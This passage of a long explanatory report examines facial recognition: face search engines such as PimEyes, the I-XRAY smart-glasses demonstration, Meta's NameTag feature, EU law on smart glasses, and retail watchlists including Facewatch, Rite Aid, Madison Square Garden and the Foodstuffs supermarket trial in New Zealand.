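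Wilding and Milmo, in *Met police computers access 'dangerous' facial recognition search engine*, report 2,337 visits to PimEyes from computers at London's Metropolitan Police in 90 days. The force said these visits were not necessarily searches, but it blocked the site once the reporters got in touch. Officers could have searched for anyone without creating an official record, so an audit like the one that caught the Clearview user in Evansville would have been impossible.

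PimEyes tried to avoid BIPA, the Illinois consent law, by staying out of the state. Its privacy policy of April 2023 claimed that it offered no services there and had blocked all data it could link to residents. Later that month, the Cook County prosecutor's staff used a computer and a phone in Illinois to search for three local public figures and a private citizen, and found all four. These results are not surprising, since Gobronidze had said that his software cannot tell which country a face comes from, and it is unlikely to do better with American states.

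The prosecutor thought this might violate BIPA but told residents to opt out. In May 2023 five of them filed a proposed class action against PimEyes, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes*. The suit has led to no publicly known judgment or payment.

### Rivals and dating profiles

Gobronidze argues that if PimEyes disappeared, others would copy it. Some already have. FaceCheck.ID, a rival that was active in August 2026, openly offers searches for other people. Its home page, *Reverse Image Search*, invites users to "Find People Online by Photo" and promises social media profiles, which PimEyes says it excludes. The page markets searches as a way to expose romance scammers and avoid dating criminals, and its gallery includes mugshots and pictures from sex offender websites.

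FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* offers similar categories from $5 a week, with two free searches for new users. Its upload page offers to find "a face" from one photo, although the words "your face" in the title suggest a privacy tool.

Wanting to check a date is reasonable, especially for a woman meeting a stranger alone. But the man has her profile picture too, and can use it to find her surname and employer before she has decided whether to trust him with them. A false match is also more serious when the gallery consists of sex offenders, because an innocent man may never learn why his date cancelled.

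Customers also have to trust these companies with sensitive pictures. In *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, Arntz (2026) reports that a researcher found an unprotected database of 9 million images belonging to ClarityCheck, a people-search service.

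## Smart glasses that could name strangers

PimEyes needs a photograph, and pointing a phone at a stranger's face tends to attract attention. Camera glasses such as Ray-Ban Meta avoid this problem because they look like ordinary thick-framed glasses and can film whatever the wearer is looking at. They cost a few hundred dollars. In September 2024, two Harvard students posted a video in which they wore a pair, walked up to strangers and greeted them as acquaintances.

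### The I-XRAY demonstration

AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, two 21-year-old engineering students, coded a system called I-XRAY in four days. It combined existing products, according to *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn't hard* (2024), a *New York Times* report reprinted in Malaysia's *The Star*. The glasses sent video to a computer, where software picked out faces and PimEyes searched the web for them. A language model used the resulting pages to suggest a name and occupation. A people-search site then supplied details such as a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives.

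The new part was the language model. Someone who uses PimEyes alone has to read the pages and work out whose face it is, but *I-XRAY*, Nguyen and Ardayfio's own account of the project, credits recent language models with making the whole search automatic. They tried the system on strangers, including Kashif Hoda, who was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked whether he was the person who worked on minority issues for Muslims in India. Hoda works in biotechnology, but he had once been a journalist and had written about marginalised communities there. Nguyen said he had read Hoda's work, and they shook hands. Hoda learned the truth a month later, when a friend told him he was in a viral video. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) describes another scene, in which Ardayfio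 greeted a woman by name and suggested that they had met through a local community foundation, and she agreed.

Her answer is the most disturbing part of the demonstration. FindFace and PimEyes could give a stalker a name to use later, but I-XRAY supplied the name while the target was still there, along with enough detail for a stalker or swindler to pass for an acquaintance.

I-XRAY was slower and less reliable than the video suggests. A search took about a minute and a half, and the system worked on about a third of the people the students tried. According to Malwarebytes' *Not Black Mirror* (2024), the students claimed to have identified dozens of people, though the system sometimes gave the wrong name. Their public account does not give the number of people tested, the share of wrong names, or how many of the addresses were correct. Both encounters took place near Harvard, where an unusual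 number of people have staff profiles or published articles, and Hoda had been a journalist. The one-in-three success rate is therefore a rough figure from a demonstration, and it may be too high for other places.

Even so, a system that works on a third of people is good enough for someone willing to approach anybody on the platform. It is less useful to a man interested in one particular woman, although he can try again with a better picture. Identification would probably get faster too. In Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*, the students said that a company that controlled the camera feed and had its own database could do the same thing in ten seconds.

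Meta correctly replied that I-XRAY would work with any camera, phone or recording device. The glasses were the easiest part to replace, but someone with a phone has to hold it up and point it, which gives the other person a chance to notice. PimEyes's owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, said he had banned two accounts linked to the students and was investigating six more. He complained that the students had given malicious people a "blueprint" (Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*).

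404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported at the time that the students did not release their code. They published instructions for opting out of face search engines and people-search sites, which they said would make tools like theirs "completely ineffective". That was too optimistic, since PimEyes had approved Cher Scarlett's opt-out in 2022 and explicit pictures of her still turned up the next month. The students admitted to Henkel and Kremer that other search engines might appear without an opt-out. They removed their own home addresses from data brokers' sites but did not try to make their faces unsearchable.

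Ardayfio defended the publicity by arguing that tens of millions of people now knew about these tools, several orders of magnitude more than might misuse them. He was probably right about the numbers, but most of those viewers still can't do much to protect themselves, and a few imitators could do serious harm.

Nguyen told a class at Harvard that the project had broken some companies' terms of service but not the law. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said that Massachusetts does not prohibit identifying people with facial recognition but forbids recording conversations without consent, even in public.

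### Meta's memo

Meta already had the two things the students lacked, the camera feed and an enormous collection of named faces. It had tried to put facial recognition into its first Ray-Bans in 2021 but gave up because of technical problems and ethical questions. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had revived the plan. According to Biometric Update's summary of the report, *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026), the feature was called Name Tag internally and would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. Meta might launch it before the end of the year.

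In an internal document, Reality Labs, the Meta division that works on the glasses, recommended launching "during a dynamic political environment", when it expected many of the civil society groups likely to attack the company to be busy with other concerns. Meta planned to release the feature at a conference for blind people before releasing it to the general public.

The memo is good evidence that somebody at Meta expected strong opposition and wanted to avoid it, but it doesn't show that the company had made a final decision to launch. It also makes the conference look partly like public relations, even though blind people are among those with the most to gain from the feature.

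On the day of the report, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and regulators in nine states, asking them to investigate and stop the plan. EPIC (2026) warned of stalking and harassment, and pointed out that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics. Identifying someone in those places can reveal their politics, religion or health.

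### The code in the app

In early June the magazine *WIRED* reported that code for NameTag was already in Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and NameTag's main components had been in it since January, according to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026). A version from May renamed the feature "Connections" and invited users to remember the people they had met.

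According to Android Authority, the code included three models for the usual steps of facial recognition. One detects the faces in a picture, another crops them, and a third turns each face into a faceprint that the app can check against others stored on the phone. If Meta activated the feature, the app would apparently alert the wearer when it recognised someone. It would also store unrecognised faces on the phone, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

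The feature did not appear to be active for consumers. The description explains how the app would compare faces, but not whose faceprints would be on the phone. Wearers might add every name themselves, or Meta might send names and faceprints from its own servers.

A phone can hold a gallery of faceprints much larger than its owner's circle of friends. Suppose a faceprint consists of 500 numbers of four bytes each, or about 2 kilobytes. Faceprints for a thousand acquaintances would then take up about 2 megabytes, no more than a photograph or two. Those for a million people would need about 2 gigabytes, which many phones could spare.

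Storing unmatched faces is the most worrying detail. Unless the app deleted them quickly, a commuter who wore the glasses on a busy train could soon be carrying faceprints of thousands of people who had never heard of the feature. Even without a name, the app could use a stored face to recognize the same man if he turned up again outside somebody's house. The storage may have a harmless purpose, since a wearer who has just met someone might want to add the name later.

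Meta's spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, said the code was "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features, that nothing had shipped to consumers, and that Meta had not made a final decision. The company also promised to be transparent about any launch and said it was "not building a central face database".

This reply is partly fair. Software companies often put unfinished features into their apps and later abandon them, and an inactive feature does not identify anyone. But Meta told the public it was still "thinking through" facial recognition while sending three working parts of such a system to customers' phones. Meta could also keep its promise about a central database and still send each wearer the faceprints of everyone on their friends list.

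Meta removed the code a day after the *WIRED* report and denied that the timing was related, according to Constantin. The denial is hard to believe. In *VICTORY*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited the public outcry for the removal. Bad publicity worked faster than the lawsuits over photo tagging, which took about six years to produce an approved settlement. However, Meta removed the code voluntarily and could put it back in any update.

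### Whose faces the glasses would know

NameTag could be a memory aid or a portable version of PimEyes, depending on its gallery. There are roughly four possibilities.

The most limited gallery would contain only people the wearer has met and chosen to add, which is what the "Connections" text suggests. The glasses would repeat a name the wearer had already learned. Wrong names would be fairly rare. If the gallery held 300 people, the wearer looked at 1,000 strangers a day, and the false match rate was one in a million, the glasses would give a stranger the wrong name about twice a week. Asking for consent would also be practical, because the two people would already be talking. But even this gallery could be dangerous. A violent man could add his former partner from an old photograph, and the glasses would alert him if she walked past in a crowd.

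The second option is to fill the gallery with the wearer's contacts on Facebook or Instagram. This would resemble Tag Suggestions, which mostly supplied the names of the uploader's friends. Meta could ask account holders to opt in, and could remove someone's face from a wearer's phone as soon as that person blocked the wearer. But many online "friends" have never met, so even with this gallery the glasses would name some strangers.

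The third option would cover everyone with a public profile, turning the glasses into a tool for identifying strangers. FindFace identified strangers from their VKontakte profiles, and within months of its launch men were using it to harass women. The glasses would also need much more accurate software, because they would compare each face with so many profiles. Meta could reduce false matches by searching only the profiles of people who live nearby, but that would also make it easier for a stalker to identify neighbours.

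Having a public social media profile does not amount to consent to be identified by smart glasses. People make their accounts public so that others can see their pictures or buy from their shop, and few expect a stranger at a bus stop to learn their name by looking at them. An opt-in version might be reasonable for events such as conferences, where people wear name badges for the same purpose.

The last option is to search for everyone, as I-XRAY did, including people who have avoided social media altogether.

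The important difference is between a gallery limited to people the wearer knows and one that includes strangers. The glasses would look the same with either, so a bystander could not tell which was in use, and the company could switch between them with an update. Bystanders therefore have little reason to trust a promise to include only acquaintances unless somebody outside the company can check it. Another manufacturer, Snap, told Context in 2024 that its Spectacles did not use facial recognition, but did not comment on whether it would let outside developers add it.

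### People who cannot recognise faces

Glasses that name faces would help some people. A blind person who enters a room may not know who is there until somebody speaks. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see well but struggle to recognise even relatives and colleagues, which is embarrassing and sometimes frightening. Ardayfio suggested that a version of I-XRAY could help people with Alzheimer's disease who no longer recognise their families, and Nguyen thought one might help emergency workers find an unconscious patient's medical records. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, thought of using one to help him learn the names of 100 students every term.

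These are strong arguments for the smaller galleries. The wearer could add relatives, colleagues and students with their permission, so recognising them doesn't require a gallery of strangers. Identifying an unconscious patient might, but a hospital could use a separate, controlled system. Blind people might also want to know who is approaching them at a conference. Glasses that read text aloud could read the person's name badge, which would give a blind wearer the same information as everyone else.

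In September 2024 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office accepted an augmented reality app into its "sandbox", a free scheme that helps companies design new products within data protection law. The app supports people's memory by reminding them about tasks and objects around the house, and it processes some data on the device and some in the cloud. An app for naming relatives could go through the same kind of review before launch.

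### The little white light

A white light on the frame of Meta's glasses signals to other people that the wearer is recording. Hoda didn't notice it, and it might not have meant much to him if he had, because he didn't know that the glasses had a camera.

Some wearers physically disable the light so that they can film secretly, according to Android Authority. Meta's glasses are supposed to stop recording if someone covers or alters the light, but *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) describes a black market in accessories that block it without triggering this protection. Men have used such glasses to film women, and boys to film girls. The publicly recorded harm from smart glasses so far is mostly secret filming, since no major company has yet offered consumers a feature that names strangers.

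Regulators see problems with the indicator light even when it works. Luxembourg's data protection commission (CNPD) points out in *Smart glasses* that the light can be hard to see in some lighting or from some angles, and does not show every function in use. The commission says a light alone does not meet the GDPR's requirement to tell people what is happening to their data. Other authorities have complained about the lack of thorough field testing to show that bystanders notice and understand these lights. Such tests would be easy to run, and manufacturers should have done them before relying on the lights.

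Apple has applied for a patent on an alternative that would use sound or vibration and include information that makes the signal hard to fake. It could protect wearers whose glasses had been hacked, but a vibration that only the wearer can feel would not alert the person in front of them. The Berlin Group, an international working group of data protection experts, suggested in 2015 that small devices could broadcast a radio signal to make their presence known. That would help only people who carry a receiver and check it.

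All of these warnings would also have to distinguish filming from identification. Someone who sees a white light may reasonably assume that the wearer is making a video, and may not mind. The light doesn't show whether software is looking up their name. Software could also compare faces without saving a video, so a light that shows only when the glasses are recording might stay off. Even a clear warning doesn't give people a choice, because a camera could easily capture a passenger's face on a crowded train before they notice the signal and turn away.

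### When private use stops being private

The GDPR may not apply to much of what people do with smart glasses, because Article 2(2)(c) excludes anything an individual does purely for personal or household purposes. Without this household exemption, someone who filmed a birthday party would have to give the guests a privacy notice. In *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* (2026), the law firm Noerr treats the exemption as central to the legal question.

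The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued a statement on the exemption on 13 October 2026. According to its announcement, as reproduced by Europrivacy (2026), the exemption covers a wearer who films family or friends or uses the glasses to translate a private conversation, but not one who posts the video on a public social media account or uses the glasses for professional, official or political activities. Wearers who are not exempt become "data controllers", so they need a legal basis for using other people's data and must respect those people's rights.

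The announcement does not cover wearers who identify strangers in the street but keep the results to themselves. Luxembourg's regulator takes a stricter line that would probably include them. It says that the GDPR is likely to apply to filming passers-by in public spaces, and that private individuals would have serious difficulty finding a legal basis for it. This seems the better reading. A man who looks up the name and address of a woman on a bus is acting for personal reasons, but she is not part of his household.

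If the GDPR does apply, so does Article 9, which gives biometric data special protection. The wearer would normally need each person's explicit consent before the software computed a faceprint, which is impossible to get when the purpose is to identify someone without speaking to them. Using the glasses to name strangers would therefore be illegal in almost any public place in the EU.

The exemption gives less help to the company that makes the glasses. The Board says that manufacturers and app providers have their own duties and cannot pass these on to their customers. This matters because regulators have little chance of catching an individual wearer but can tell a company with European offices and customers not to offer the feature. Meta, unlike Clearview or PimEyes, has too much business in Europe to ignore them. Meta might argue that it doesn't control faceprints that never leave a customer's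 phone, but nobody has yet tested that argument on NameTag because the product does not exist.

Other laws still apply to wearers who are exempt from the GDPR, but they have gaps. In France, filming someone in a private place without their consent can lead to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. Luxembourg has a similar offence, punishable by eight days to a year in prison, a fine of €251 to €5,000, or both. Neither offence would cover the people at Harvard's station, because a station is open to the public. Luxembourg also requires consent for a photograph in which someone is the main subject, and people can sue to enforce this. That rule could help someone who knew the wearer had taken the picture.

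### What the regulators have done

The French regulator, the CNIL, surveyed 2,128 adults online in January 2026 and found that 67% considered smart glasses a risk to privacy. It published the result in June with an action plan (CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026)). The survey is evidence that people are worried, but it can't show how often wearers misuse the glasses. The plan consists mainly of public events and more work with other authorities. The CNIL also advised wearers to tell people nearby, switch off functions they don't need, turn the glasses off wherever phones must be off, and get consent before posting pictures of anyone. Considerate wearers will probably follow this advice, but the main problem is people who may ignore it.

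One of the CNIL's arguments is more convincing than the survey. Glasses can film everything the wearer looks at, whether at home, at work or on the beach, while a phone films only what its owner points it at. The CNIL fears that people who can never be sure whether someone is recording them will start to censor themselves. This is speculative, but the European Court of Human Rights had a similar concern about the effect of police cameras on protesters in Glukhin's case.

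The CNIL also published a compendium of the G7 privacy authorities' approaches, likewise titled *Smart glasses* (2026). Much of it comes from years-old guidance, including a 2014 EU opinion on connected devices in general. So regulators had worried about hidden recording and bystanders' consent for more than a decade, while the products became cheaper and harder to recognise. The compendium acknowledges that getting consent from people in the background of a recording can be practically impossible.

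Its discussion of Japan suggests another approach. Japanese courts tend to dismiss complaints about fixed security cameras unless the owner installed them to follow a particular person. Glasses with facial recognition and location data could track someone from place to place, so a court might treat them more strictly and order the wearer to stop or pay damages. This focus on stalking is sensible, but it would do little for someone whom a hundred wearers each identified once.

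The Board's October statement is the most authoritative of these documents, although the Board calls it preliminary. The Board wants warnings that are reliable and hard to ignore, such as bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs. A distinctive design might work best, because people could recognise the glasses before the wearer started recording. But manufacturers are least likely to adopt this option willingly, since they have spent years making the glasses look normal.

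With the statement, the Board published *The connected gaze*, a report it had commissioned from a digital sociologist. Based on interviews with people who use smart glasses and people who don't, the report found that individuals are in some cases starting to use the glasses to watch one another and collect evidence. Interviews can show that this happens and what it is like, but not how common it is.

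### Banned at the door

Restaurants, pubs and theatres in Britain began banning Meta's glasses in the summer of 2026, and petitioners asked Parliament to ban the sale of smart glasses. Courts in New York and Philadelphia do not allow visitors to wear them, and some exam rooms have similar rules. *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) describes a wider move from warnings to restrictions.

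A venue can introduce such a rule without waiting for a legislature, and it protects everybody inside, including people who have never heard of facial recognition. It works best in a courthouse, where guards already check everyone at the entrance. It is harder to enforce in a restaurant, where a waiter has to recognise the glasses across a dim room and then argue with a customer. Some wearers will need their prescription lenses to see properly, and some blind customers will use the glasses to read the menu. A fair rule would make exceptions for them, or at least let people keep the glasses on with the camera switched off, although staff would then have to take the wearer's word that it was off.

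So far, the lawsuits are about recording. A proposed class action in California accuses Meta of failing to tell customers that it sends videos from the glasses to outside contractors for review. Some contractors may have seen nudity, sex and people using the toilet. In August 2026, a German advocacy group filed a criminal complaint over Meta's glasses. Like noyb's complaint against Clearview, it is only a request for prosecutors to investigate. The California case could lead to money or better disclosure for people who own the glasses, but it is less likely to help the people they filmed, who were never Meta's customers.

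### The argument that existing law is enough

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that defended facial recognition after NIST's 2019 study, considers most of this an overreaction. Ambrose points out that people made the same complaints about phone cameras, and before that about cameras in general. Anyone can already livestream from a phone all day without a warning light. All 50 US states have laws on recording conversations, hospitals have to follow federal rules on medical information, and courts ban phone recordings as well as glasses. Ambrose would apply these rules to glasses instead of writing special ones.

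This is a good argument about filming. A secret video of someone in a changing room is equally harmful whether it comes from glasses or a phone, and a law that mentions only glasses will be out of date as soon as someone puts a camera in an earring. Ambrose also makes a useful proposal to ban accessories that hide the recording light. American law already prohibits devices that jam GPS signals, and many states prohibit covers that hide number plates from toll cameras. Sellers are easier to find than secret users, so a ban could have some effect even if it would not stop people from modifying their own glasses.

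The argument is much weaker for identification. Laws on recording conversations protect speech, and a face search needs no sound. Medical privacy rules bind hospitals and insurers, not a visitor who recognises a patient in the waiting room. Hartzog explained that the students were free to identify Hoda in Massachusetts. Illinois requires consent for faceprints, but most states have no comparable law that a bystander could use in court.

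The comparison with early cameras is also incomplete, because a stranger who took someone's picture in 1900, or even in 2010, still didn't know that person's name. Ambrose recommends one new law, a comprehensive federal privacy act, but the United States still did not have one when the article appeared in October 2026.

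## Face recognition at the doors of shops, arenas and parks

Shops and arenas use live facial recognition mainly to keep out people they have banned. A restaurant may also scan the face of everyone who comes in, even if it turns away customers wearing camera glasses. These watchlists are far smaller than Clearview's gallery, but the owner of the building chooses who goes on them, and people often learn they are listed only when a guard asks them to leave.

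### How a private watchlist works

British shops can subscribe to a service called Facewatch. When staff believe that someone has stolen from or threatened them, they upload the person's picture and the reason for their suspicion. According to Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the company accepts an entry only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an unlawful act. That is a much lower standard than a conviction. Cameras then compare every visitor with the watchlist and alert staff to a match.

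Facewatch keeps a person's picture for a year after their last offence, its chief executive said in Biometric Update's *Facewatch counters Big Brother Watch's biometric surveillance claims, plans expansion*. The company also shares pictures with other subscribing shops, within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in the countryside. A 46-mile radius covers more than 6,600 square miles, so shops in several counties can receive the picture of someone accused in one village shop.

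Sharing helps catch thieves who move from shop to shop, but it also spreads mistakes. Big Brother Watch (2026) describes how a shop wrongly put Danielle Horan on Facewatch's list as a thief. Other shops in her area received her faceprint and the accusation, and staff twice threw her out. In another case, the software mistook a teenager called Sara for a shoplifter at a Home Bargains store. Staff searched her bag and removed her, and other shops with the same software barred her too.

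More accurate software would have helped Sara. Horan's problem, like that of the young man detained in the Moscow metro, was an error in the watchlist, so more accurate software would only have made it harder for her to shop without another confrontation.

An accused shopper who wants to get off Facewatch's watchlist has to deal with a company they may never have heard of, because Facewatch is legally responsible for the list and decides which shops receive which alerts. Facewatch presents this arrangement as a convenience for the shops. Big Brother Watch complains in *Shops' use of live facial recognition* that people must send such companies their identity document, name and date of birth to get answers. Some people have needed the group's help to request their data or start legal action.

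The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, investigated Facewatch, including its shared national watchlist, and closed the case without taking action. It accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose. According to Big Brother Watch, the regulator also held that shops could list only serious or repeat offenders. The limit is sensible, but shops do not seem to follow it reliably. A 64-year-old woman ended up on a watchlist after staff falsely accused her of stealing paracetamol worth less than £1. The government plans a code for businesses, which could make the limit clearer.

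### Rite Aid's thousands of false alerts

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without taking reasonable steps to protect customers. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations but settled, so no court has ruled on them.

Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were poor, including screenshots from security cameras and photographs taken on employees' phones. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". If the software reported a match, employees were supposed to ask the person to leave, and to call the police if the person refused. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and told employees not to reveal it.

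One picture produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Those alerts made up nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in the period. If the alerts had been spread evenly over a list of that size, each picture would have produced one or two at most. A few bad pictures can evidently do a lot of damage, and Rite Aid could have found them by counting each picture's alerts. The FTC alleged that the company kept no proper record of false matches. Rite Aid had also never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software, even though the supplier disclaimed all responsibility for accuracy in the contract.

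Human review of alerts is a safeguard only if employees compare the two faces before acting, and Rite Aid's employees did not always do so. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* describes an alert that matched a Black woman to an entry for "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mismatch. In another store, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

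Rite Aid's choice of stores made the harm more unequal. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The software was also more likely to give false alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had developed from them. After the ban, it would have to tell people when it put them on a watchlist or acted on an alert, and answer complaints in writing. These are good rules for any private watchlist, but they applied only to Rite Aid. The company told The Record, a news site, that the system had been a "pilot program" in a limited number of stores, but it ran for eight years. The chain closed its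 last stores in October 2025, less than two years into its ban.

### Madison Square Garden's list of lawyers

Rite Aid intended to list people it suspected of crimes, whereas Madison Square Garden Entertainment (MSG), which runs the New York arena and several theatres, used facial recognition against people whose firms were suing it.

MSG had originally installed the technology to keep out people it considered dangerous. In June 2022 it began keeping out lawyers too, according to Biometric Update's *NYC venue company MSGE loses bid to dismiss biometric privacy suit*. The ban covered everyone at a firm with a case against MSG, whether or not they worked on the case. The New York State Bar Association's *Final Report* (2023) includes an estimate that the ban affected about 90 firms and thousands of lawyers. MSG could find photos of them on the firms' websites. No guard could have memorised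 so many faces, so the policy would have been nearly impossible to enforce without software.

In the best-known case, a mother was taking a Girl Scout troop to see the Rockettes, a dance company, at Radio City Music Hall. Face recognition correctly identified her, and guards turned her away because of her employer.

Lawyers from one of the banned firms, Davidoff Hutcher & Citron, sued under an old New York civil rights law that requires theatres and concert halls to admit people with valid tickets. In November 2022 Judge Lyle Frank ordered MSG to let in ticket-holders for plays and concerts. But MSG could still refuse to sell tickets or cancel them before the holder reached the door, as ABA Journal's *Girl Scouts mom is ousted from Rockettes show* explains. The company promptly wrote to tell lawyers that their tickets were invalid.

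The Appellate Division, First Department, agreed with Frank about the right to enter but cancelled his order in March 2023. *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (2023) sets two limits on that right. The law lists theatres, music halls, opera houses and circuses, but not sports arenas, so it applies to the Garden only when it hosts a concert or a show. Someone who is wrongly turned away can claim money but cannot get a court order to be let in. The statutory penalty is between $100 and $500, which is unlikely to deter an arena owner.

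That June, Frank ruled in favour of Myron Rabij, a lawyer at the firm. MSG had identified him by his face and turned him away from a theatre event although he had a valid ticket, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Caught in the act* (2023). In December the Appellate Division, First Department also let the firm's remaining civil rights claims go ahead.

A separate federal lawsuit relied on New York City's biometric law, which forbids businesses to profit from sharing biometric data. The plaintiffs argued that MSG profited because the ban discouraged people from suing it. Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case in May 2024 because MSG had shared the data with a supplier it was paying, and he reasoned that a company does not profit by buying a service. Biometric Update's *MSGE wins dismissal of biometric data privacy law allegations* quotes his caveat, "as objectionable as defendant's use of biometric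 data may be".

The state's liquor regulator charged MSG with breaking a rule that venues selling alcohol must be open to the public. Kost (2026), in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*, reports that the regulator dropped those charges in July 2026. Three venues instead paid $10,000 each over an unauthorised corporate change. The regulator said that this was not an endorsement of MSG's practices.

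Four years of litigation had settled much of the law on theatre tickets but very little of the law on face recognition. In Illinois, MSG would have needed each lawyer's written consent before taking a faceprint.

### A fan under surveillance

MSG has also used its system to follow an individual. In 2026 the magazine *Wired* obtained a security report on a trans woman, to whom it gave the pseudonym Nina Richards. She had a season ticket for the New York Knicks basketball team and knew many of the staff and players. On one Pride Night, security staff recorded her movements minute by minute as she bought a drink and hot dogs, changed seats, and went in and out of the toilets. Noah Shachtman, one of the reporters, described the document in Democracy Now!'s *The Shocking Secrets of MSG's Surveillance Machine*.

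Madison Square Garden (MSG) surveilled one woman for two years, partly to stop her from appearing on television, according to Democracy Now!'s *Facial Recognition Technology Used to Monitor Sports Fans at Madison Square Garden* (2026). A former security worker told *Wired* that the company had targeted her solely because she was trans. MSG eventually banned her. Shachtman said there had also been some kind of legal dispute, so her gender may not have been the reason for the ban.

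Because there is a written report, this is much stronger evidence than most claims about facial recognition and stalking. Guards could have followed her by eye on a single evening, but facial recognition can pick out the same person at every visit, even if no guard on duty knows her. The system was also less selective than its defenders suggest. Shachtman said that screenshots from the Sphere, MSG's venue in Las Vegas, showed a girl of about eight to ten labelled as a highest-priority threat.

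Some New York politicians want to ban such systems. Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, describes a city bill that would stop businesses open to the public from using faces, voices or other biometric features to identify or verify customers. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation, the same sum as in Illinois. By August 2026 the bill had the support of the mayor's administration and 28 of the 51 council members, but not the speaker, whose backing it needs. In the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P. applauds NYC Council ban on surveillance pricing*, campaigners welcomed the council's ban on using personal data to charge different people different prices, and repeated their call for a face-scan ban.

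MSG responded to the bill by saying that people have always recognised each other's faces and now simply do it electronically. But a doorman relying on memory can recognise only people he has seen, such as someone from last week's fight, while MSG can spot thousands of lawyers its guards have never met.

The bill's supporters also cited a cyberattack that exposed MSG's visitor data in the summer of 2026. The stolen files included a three-page dossier on Evan Greer, a campaigner against the company's use of facial recognition.

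### The New Zealand supermarket trial

A complete ban would also stop a shop from recognising a man who punched a cashier last month. The best evidence for letting shops do this comes from New Zealand, where the grocery company Foodstuffs North Island tested live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets between February and September 2024. The country's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, ran an inquiry alongside the trial.

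Foodstuffs designed its system much more carefully than Rite Aid did. Staff could list only people involved in seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence. They could not list anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable, and stores did not share their lists. The system deleted nearly all the faces of ordinary shoppers within a minute. Two trained staff members had to check each alert before anyone acted on it, according to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster. Foodstuffs could not use the pictures to train software.

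An evaluation commissioned by the company compared these supermarkets with similar ones without the system, and estimated that the system reduced seriously harmful behaviour by 16%. Webster accepted that the trial had worked, with the clearest effect on serious violent incidents, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. The comparison stores make this much better evidence than Moscow's arrest counts. But a seven-month trial in 25 stores can give only a rough estimate, and some violent customers may have gone to another shop.

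Foodstuffs' trial in New Zealand scanned 225.9 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. The country has just over 5 million people, so the system must have scanned many shoppers repeatedly. It gave 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them, or one for every 187,000 scans. Staff did not confirm the other 534, nearly a third of the alerts, which is a good reason to have staff check them.

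Even with two checks, the inquiry recorded nine misidentifications. In one, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua ordered Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, to leave, although she offered identification. Foodstuffs blamed human error. It raised the threshold during the trial to reduce mistakes. Nine errors in seven months is a low number for 25 busy supermarkets, but the number could become large if every shop in the country adopted the system. Sagen argued in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* that accuracy was a serious problem, and the commissioner remained concerned about the effect on Māori and Pacific people.

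Webster concluded in June 2025 that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. He found that the intrusion was high but that the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. He did not approve the technology for every retailer, and Warner, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, stressed that the result was "not a green light". A shop that installed similar cameras without a short, local watchlist could not rely on Webster's findings.

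### Bunnings and Kmart in Australia

Australia has also tried to separate violence from ordinary shop crime. Bunnings, a hardware chain, used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 to spot people it considered dangerous. In November 2024 the privacy commissioner ruled this illegal, finding that customers had not consented and often did not know about the scans because signs were unclear or missing. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists three further findings, about staff training, written policies, and intrusion beyond what the threat justified.

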